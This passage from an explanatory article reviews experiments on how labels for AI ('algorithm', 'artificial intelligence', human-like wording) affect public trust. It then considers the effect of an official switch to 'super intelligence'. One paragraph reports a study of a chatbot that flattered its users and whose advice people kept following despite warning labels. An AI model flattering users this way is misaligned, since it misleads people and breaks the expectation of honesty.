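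The closest experiment is in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021). In the first study, each of 397 people, most of them in Britain, rated a system described with one of ten terms, including "algorithm", "computer program", "robot" and "artificial intelligence". Participants learned nothing else about the system, so any difference in ratings between the terms had to come from the name.

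The name changed first impressions a good deal. It explained 44 percent of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 18 percent in how competent, and 14 percent in how controllable. People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than an "algorithm" and less controllable than a "computer program". But when Langer and colleagues asked whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the name made no significant difference. They suspect the comparison led people to think of every system simply as "not a human".

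In the second study, 622 people read a short story about an employee called Chris. In one version a system assigned him maintenance work, and in the other it judged his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The researchers again changed only the name of the decision-maker, with a human manager for comparison. Overall, people trusted "artificial intelligence" less than an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model", and thought its decisions less fair. The task affected trust more than the name did, and the name mattered more for the task people already disliked having a system do. When the system judged Chris's performance, average trust ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, depending on the name. When it only assigned him work, the range was 4.60 to 5.28.

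Later experiments mostly found smaller effects, although they varied descriptions or labels rather than the name of the technology. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) had 954 people choose between pairs of fictional products, one described in human-like language and the other in plainer terms. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the human-like version, though the human-like description did help a few products. Of the people who chose IntelliTrade, a recommendation tool, in the first round, 64 percent had seen the human-like description.

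Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines that described car technology as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgements of specific driving scenarios, but it made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large test. Its 815 American participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages about it. Some read about systems that "think" and "make decisions", while others read the same material in more mechanical language. The evidence favoured no difference between the two groups on twelve of thirteen measures, including fear of losing control and AI's effect on society, and was inconclusive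 on the thirteenth.

Another group read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and came away with a distinctly worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance probably matters more than its style, but warn that small effects could build up over years of exposure.

Even a label that changes opinions may not change behavior. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people in which researchers attached warnings to a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. The more explicit warnings made the chatbot seem less objective, but had little effect on how much people followed its advice.

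### What "super intelligence" might do

These results suggest that the new name will probably have most effect on people who know little about a system, such as job applicants told only that "SI" will score their interviews. They may well expect it to be more capable than "AI" and harder to control. People who use ChatGPT every day have plenty of other information, so the name will probably matter less to them.

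Whether people will like the name is much harder to predict. In experiments by Langer and colleagues, participants saw "artificial intelligence" as more competent than an "algorithm" but trusted it less, so a grander name can impress people and put them off at the same time. "Super" is a term of praise in everyday English, which might reassure people. But Jean-Pierre Dubé, the marketing professor, told Agence France-Presse that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" seems "far more worrisome".

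The articles in the experiment by Hou and colleagues suggest that the name could also alarm people indirectly, by leading them to material that changes their minds, even if the name itself has little effect. Someone who gets a letter about "Super Intelligence" and looks the term up will find Bostrom, Wang and the call for a prohibition.

None of these experiments involved a word that a president had ordered the government to use, as Trump did with "super intelligence." He also called the term's critics the enemy. Some people will judge the term by their opinion of Trump, regardless of their views on AI. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 58 percent of voters were dissatisfied with his approach to AI and 25 percent were satisfied.
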